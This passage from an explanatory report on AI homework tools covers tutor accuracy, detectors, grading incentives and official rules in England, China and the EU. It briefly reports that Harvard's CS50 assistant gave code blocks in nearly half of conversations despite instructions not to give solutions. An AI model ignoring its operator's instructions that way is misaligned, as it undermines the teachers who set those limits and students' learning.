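Georgia Tech gave slightly different totals in 2025, 78.7% and 30.7%, with Jill Watson's accuracy ranging from 75% to 97% depending on the source material. These figures come from test questions, not students' own, although the university's headline says that Jill Watson outperforms ChatGPT "in real classrooms". In a comparison on a real course, 66% of students with Jill Watson got an A, compared with 62% of those without it. That gap could easily be chance, even if all of the 600 or so students on the course took part. The team that develops Jill Watson also works under a start-up. *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026), from AI-ALOE, the research institute behind the project, reports that more than 10,000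 students on Georgia Tech's online master's course used at least one of the institute's tools last year, but it doesn't give a separate figure for Jill Watson.

Harvard's assistant for CS50, its introductory computer science course, searches lecture captions in 30-second segments. For *Teaching CS50 with AI*, Liu, Zenke and colleagues had a senior staff member review the 64 answers it posted on the course forum in summer 2023. The assistant correctly answered 22 of the 25 questions about course content and 30 of the 39 about administration. The researchers attribute the lower score to syllabus changes that GPT-4 lacked information about and that lecture captions would not necessarily have mentioned. The next term, staff endorsed 70 of the assistant's 180 answers. The other 110 were not necessarily wrong, because students had moved most of their questions elsewhere and may have brought only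 the hardest to the forum.

By November 2024, about 211,000 people had used the assistant, at an average cost of $1.50 per student per year. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Improving AI in CS50*, found blocks of code in 48% of conversations, although the assistant had instructions not to give direct solutions. Some of these will have been harmless examples, but the researchers say that students could turn others into complete solutions with small changes. The share rose from 44% to 56% when the researchers moved from GPT-4 to the newer GPT-4o. Lecture captions can help keep replies accurate, but they don't stop the assistant from doing students' homework.

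### Whether students open the source

A textbook link can protect students from a wrong answer only if they open it. In a small study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), people answering factual questions with ChatGPT looked for sources to confirm the details, but they had no homework to finish and were taking part in research on how people judge such answers. None of the evaluations of course assistants described here appears to report how often students opened the cited page. They usually measure whether students liked the tool. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026), for example, reports that 83.4% agreed that it helped them learn. Satisfied students may be the least likely to check. In the autumn 2023 survey at Harvard, 69% were generally or very confident that the CS50 tools were accurate, although the course had told them not to assume this.

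In a 2025 study by Tiffany Li and colleagues, learners had a textbook and a search engine but still reported few of the chatbot's errors. In a 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested whether changing the chatbot's style would help. Shorter replies made learners better at spotting errors of logic, probably because a faulty step is easier to see in less text. But learners did not consult other resources any more often, and a short reply alone does not help a beginner catch a false fact.

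In another version, the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners accepted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. This may be because a constant warning doesn't help learners tell which replies to doubt. If four replies in 100 are wrong, a warning on every reply is misplaced 96 times, and a learner who takes it seriously will also ignore correct help. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the warnings more credible and keep people learning once they stop relying on the chatbot. Like the 2025 study, theirs lacked full random assignment. Jill Watson's warning appears only when the support check fails, which should make it more informative if the check is accurate.

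### A link instead of an answer

Most tools put the link beside the answer. For the cinema problem, the student would see the equation, the number 16 and a reference to page 84 of the textbook. Someone who only wants to finish has no reason to open the book. A tool could instead withhold the answer and refer the student to a similar worked problem about bus fares on page 84. The student then has to read the example, work out which parts match and set up the equation alone.

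Referring students to a textbook page deals with both wrong answers and dependence. The AI gives no mathematics of its own, so the worst it can do is choose an unhelpful page, which a student can usually recognize. The student also still gets practice, as long as the page shows a similar problem. If it shows the solution to the same problem, the student can copy it, which is more reliable than copying from a chatbot but no better as practice.

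The drawback of a textbook page is that it can't respond to the student. A student who doesn't see why there are 40 − *a* child tickets may read about bus fares and still be stuck, and a weak reader may give up sooner. A tool could start with the page and add a hint if the student comes back with an attempt. Kumar and colleagues found that people learn more from an explanation if they try the problem first, which gives some support to that order.

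No published trial seems to have compared giving students a textbook link along with the answer to giving them the link instead of the answer. Such a trial would need to record more than clicks, since students who get only a link will open it more often simply because they have nothing else. It would also need to track what students used next, because they could still get the answer from an ordinary chatbot.

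## Supervision, redesigned homework and official rules

A checked answer is still easy to copy, so some teachers are changing the homework. Al Rabanera teaches maths at a California high school to students struggling to earn enough credits to graduate. According to The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026), he no longer assigns homework problems that students can paste whole into a chatbot. His students work out the interest and monthly payments on a car, make posters, do design challenges in class and write their own word problems about things that interest them.

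A chatbot can write a word problem about skateboarding as easily as it can solve one, so a personal topic does little to stop students from using AI. In-class work is safer because Rabanera can see who is doing it.

### How marks reward copying

Luis, who copied his homework in the earlier example, got 100% on it and 30% on Friday's test. Suppose that if he had done the work himself, he would have matched Dana's 60% and 70%. His overall grade then depends on how much the homework counts:

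| Homework's share of the grade | Luis does the work | Luis copies | What Luis expects if he copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| 20% | 68 | 44 | 76 |
| 50% | 65 | 65 | 85 |
| 80% | 62 | 86 | 94 |

Copying raises the student's grade only if homework counts for more than half of it. The Chinese exam study implies a similar threshold, about 53%, for a student with 70 in both homework and exams whose homework score rose by 18% and exam score fell by 20%.

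The last column assumes that Luis expects to get 70% on the test whether or not he copies. That mistake is plausible, since the students in the Turkish trial didn't notice that the chatbot had reduced their learning. A student who makes it will think copying raises their grade whenever homework counts toward it. If homework counts for nothing, copying gains Luis no marks but still saves him 35 minutes, and skipping the homework entirely would save him another five.

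### Four ways to change homework

Imagine a class of 30 with four one-hour maths lessons a week and two 40-minute homework assignments. These are the weekly costs of four changes that schools are trying:

| Change | Lesson time used |
|---|---|
| Ungraded homework and a ten-minute supervised quiz | 10 minutes (4%) |
| All homework moved into class | 80 minutes (33%) |
| A three-minute oral check for every student | 90 minutes (38%) |
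| No homework | None, but students lose 80 minutes of practice |

The quiz keeps copied homework from raising a student's grade, because the teacher marks only work done under supervision. Students like Luis also find out within days that they learned less by copying. In 2021, Chunliang Yang and colleagues combined 222 studies of classroom quizzes and found that the quizzes raised later achievement by about 0.5 standard deviations, though in some of those studies the comparison group did no extra study.

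Removing marks from homework is riskier. In a study published in 2013, Andrew Grodner and Nicholas Rupp randomly assigned economics students at an American university to compulsory or optional homework. Those who had to hand it in scored 5% to 6% higher on tests. That was before chatbots, when students probably did more of their homework themselves. A weekly quiz on the same material might replace the lost incentive, but students would have to believe that doing the homework helps.

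Moving homework into class helps ensure that students do the practice themselves and that the grade reflects their own work. In the ALEKS placement tests, the signs of AI use disappeared under supervision. To free class time, some teachers have students watch explanations at home and solve problems in class. This is called a flipped classroom. Elizabeth Setren and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial at West Point, the US military academy. It produced a short-term gain in maths but none in economics, and no lasting gain on average. The gap between stronger and weaker students widened.

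In an oral check, a teacher might ask what 40 − *a* stands for in the cinema problem. A student who copied the solution may not know, and one who studied it to prepare for the question has at least learned something. Checking five students a week would take only 15 minutes and reach everyone in six weeks. But shy students and those still learning the language may understand more than they can explain aloud. There also seem to be no trials testing whether such checks reduce copying.

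Dropping homework stops students from copying answers, but it also removes the practice. In 2006, Harris Cooper and colleagues reviewed two decades of American research and found a much stronger link between homework and achievement in grades 7 to 12 than in earlier grades. A primary school may therefore lose little by dropping homework, but a sixteen-year-old preparing for an algebra exam could lose a lot. The evidence is mostly correlational, and it comes from a time when students usually did their homework themselves.

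### Rules for each assignment

Other teachers keep homework and tell students how much AI they may use. In *84% of students use AI for homework*, DeJager (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Assessment Scale, which helps teachers match the AI use they allow to what an assignment is meant to measure. One task might allow no AI, another might allow it for ideas if students hand in their notes, and a third might ask students to find faults in an AI answer.

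Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu argued in 2025 that such instructions achieve little unless the task changes, because a teacher can't see whether students follow them at home. Many schools have not yet issued any instructions. About three in ten of the educators DeJager surveyed said their district had a formal AI policy. The article's headline gives the figure as three in ten schools, but the survey covered 435 people, 303 of them in Wisconsin, and was not nationally representative.

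### AI detectors

To enforce these rules, many teachers rely on detectors, software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. DeJager cites a 2025 survey of American teachers of grades 6 to 12, in which 43% used detectors regularly and another 27% had tried them. Broward County's schools in Florida are spending more than $550,000 on a three-year contract with Turnitin, a long-established supplier, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025).

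Detectors work on prose, so they can't help with the cinema problem, where a copied answer of 16 looks the same as one the student worked out. Their accuracy on essays is disputed, partly because the best-known studies are from 2023. In one, members of the European Network for Academic Integrity tested 14 tools and, according to The Independent, judged them unsuitable as evidence of misconduct. The tools missed about 20% of AI-written texts, 52% of those edited by hand and 71% of those reworded by paraphrasing software. In another, detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers.

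Newer results on AI detectors vary widely. Mike Perkins, who studies academic integrity and helped create the assessment scale, told NPR that detectors are "not fit for purpose". But Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested four detectors in 2025, and the best one, Pangram, almost never flagged human writing as AI-generated in medium and long passages. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* concludes that no single accuracy figure applies to all detectors, and that false accusations are most common for students who learned English later.

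Turnitin accepts that its detector will miss some AI writing in exchange for fewer false accusations. In Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, a Turnitin vice-president says the company aims to keep false positives below 1% and doesn't report scores under 20%. He thinks a result should start a conversation between teacher and student.

Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false accusations. Northern Illinois University gives the example of 2.235 million new American college students writing ten essays each. At that rate, AI detectors would wrongly flag about 223,500 of those essays.

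The reliability of a flag also depends on how many students cheat and how well they hide it. Suppose AI wrote 120 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest essays. It will flag 96 AI essays and about nine honest ones, so about one flag in 12 is false. If the 120 students use paraphrasing software and the detector catches only 29% of their essays, it will flag about 35 of them and the same nine honest ones, so about one flag in five is false and most of the AI essays go undetected.

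Students find it hard to disprove a false accusation of using AI. Newswav's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* quotes a student who said she had faced three in one school year, in two classes. "It's mentally exhausting," she told NPR, "because it's like I know this is my work". Drafts and a short conversation about the essay are better evidence than a detector's score, though both take up the teacher's time.

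### Official rules in three places

Governments can also regulate the tools. England, China and the European Union (EU) have each published rules that bear on homework help:

| | England | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on answers | Hints first, with a full solution only after an attempt | No independent use of open-ended generators in primary school; older students should not simply copy | None for ordinary homework helpers |
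| Accuracy | No explicit rule for answers | Teachers' responsibility | Only for high-risk systems |
| Human checking | Reports to teachers, but no approval of each reply | Supervision by teachers and parents | Only for high-risk systems |
| Checks on compliance | No inspection or certification described | Local supervision, with unclear enforcement | Regulators, from December 2027 |

### England: an attempt before the answer

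The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards, updated in January, for companies that supply AI to schools and colleges. Under a new section on students' thinking, products should not, by default, give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. They should ask for a first step or the student's current understanding, begin with hints, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt".

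The department also expects products to detect when students let the AI do their thinking and to report it to teachers. Signs include pasting text into an answer box and clicking a button to reveal a solution. Students can usually turn off study mode in general chatbots, but the standards call for some friction, or a teacher's approval, before a student can switch to a mode that gives solutions more readily.

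These rules fit the evidence that people learn more from an explanation after trying the problem, but they may be too blunt for some students. The standards count revealing a worked example as handing over thinking, so a product might report both Priya, who studied the last hint for half a minute, and Sam, who copied it in three seconds. The standards also don't define a genuine attempt. If "idk" or a random number is enough, students will soon learn to type one. The department is now working with the University of Oxford on practical examples of what the standards mean, according to AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*.

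The standards don't explicitly require answers to be correct, so a tutor could follow every rule about hints and still lead a student to a wrong answer. Their closest guidance to suppliers is that products should perform as intended and should not mislead users, flatter them or show "unjustified confidence".

Companies and schools largely judge for themselves whether a product meets the standards, although the data protection and online safety laws that the standards refer to are binding. Tim Davies of the campaign group Connected by Data suspects that many tools now in schools fall short. Davies also notes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) that many of the changes reflect what students asked for. But the standards cover products for educational settings, so they do little about a student who opens ChatGPT on a phone at home.

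### China: limits by age

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) puts most of the responsibility on schools, teachers and families. Under the guide, primary pupils should not use open-ended content generation on their own, though teachers may use it in class. Middle-school students may examine the logic of what AI produces, and high-school students may explore how the technology works.

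Under the guide, students of any age should avoid simply copying AI output into homework, and should consult good textbooks or other authoritative sources before turning to AI. This is close to giving students a textbook page instead of an answer, except that the student has to choose the textbook. Teachers must not use AI to answer students' questions directly, and should not rely too heavily on AI plagiarism detectors. They are also responsible for the accuracy of what they teach with AI. The guide sets no limit on the tools' error rate and does not require a person to approve each reply.

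Local education departments are supposed to keep a "whitelist" of tools allowed in schools, and schools are supposed to supervise their use. However, China Media Project's *AI Joins China's Primary Schools* (2025) points out that the guide is not a law or regulation, and that it is unclear how strictly schools will enforce it. The students in the Chinese exam study were all past primary school, so the strictest limit would not have applied to them.

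### The EU: strict on grading, not on homework help

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which must perform accurately and allow human oversight. These include systems that evaluate learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this category to systems whose evaluations affect a student's grades, qualifications or progress through education. An AI system that marks a quiz counting towards a final grade is high-risk, but a tutor that only gives feedback is not. A tool that students choose for themselves is also not high-risk, unless it leads to a recognised qualification.

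General chatbots, answer sites and most AI tutors therefore fall outside the category when students use them for homework. A tutor could fall within it if teachers used its progress reports to decide grades. The company could not avoid this by having a person check the output, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose.

This reading is open to challenge. The Act covers evaluating learning outcomes even when the results are used "to steer the learning process" (quoted in Media & Learning, 2026), and adaptive tutors use results this way when they choose a student's next problem. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that even the final guidelines will not be binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

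The draft similarly classes software that watches students for cheating during an exam as high-risk, but not software that checks finished homework for plagiarism. A school that replaces homework marks with supervised tests could therefore face stricter rules for its AI marking and monitoring than for the homework tools that prompted the change.

None of the high-risk education rules applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date. The EU postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. Companies first judge for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list is exempt, for example because it only does a narrow administrative task. If they decide it is, they must record their reasons and show them to regulators on request, as Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* explains.

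### Students with no one else to ask

When a school bans AI, students whose parents know algebra or can pay someone who does still have help, but those whose parents work evenings or don't speak the school's language may have none. Blocking AI on school devices can widen the gap further, since students with their own laptops can still use it. Supporters of access argue that an imperfect tutor is better than none, and that a school can't fairly take AI away without offering something else.

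China's guide makes some allowance for this. It says teachers must not use AI to answer students' questions directly, but it encourages the use of AI "digital teachers" in areas short of teachers, where they answer questions and refer complex problems to people.

The usual reply is that a chatbot that hands over answers doesn't give these students what a tutor gives their classmates. In the Chinese exam study, even the weakest students lost marks after they started using AI. Better tools haven't reliably closed the gap either. Gemini helped stronger students most in Sierra Leone, and struggling pupils in Tennessee seldom asked Khanmigo for help. Marks for unsupervised homework also favour students with help at home, from a parent or a machine, so basing grades on supervised work removes one of the advantages those students have.

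This reply is more convincing against unlimited answers than against all AI help. A student stuck on 40 − *a* at nine in the evening may give up without a hint, and the poor average results of unsupervised use don't prove that this student would be better off alone. Under England's standards, the student would still have a tutor, but one that delays the answer. A total ban would remove that help unless the school replaced it.

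That help could be a supervised homework room after school, with a teacher and perhaps an AI tutor that gives hints. Students would get practice, and the teacher could notice when they were stuck or copying. But the school would have to pay the teacher, and some of the students with the least help at home would miss out because they have to catch a bus or look after younger children.
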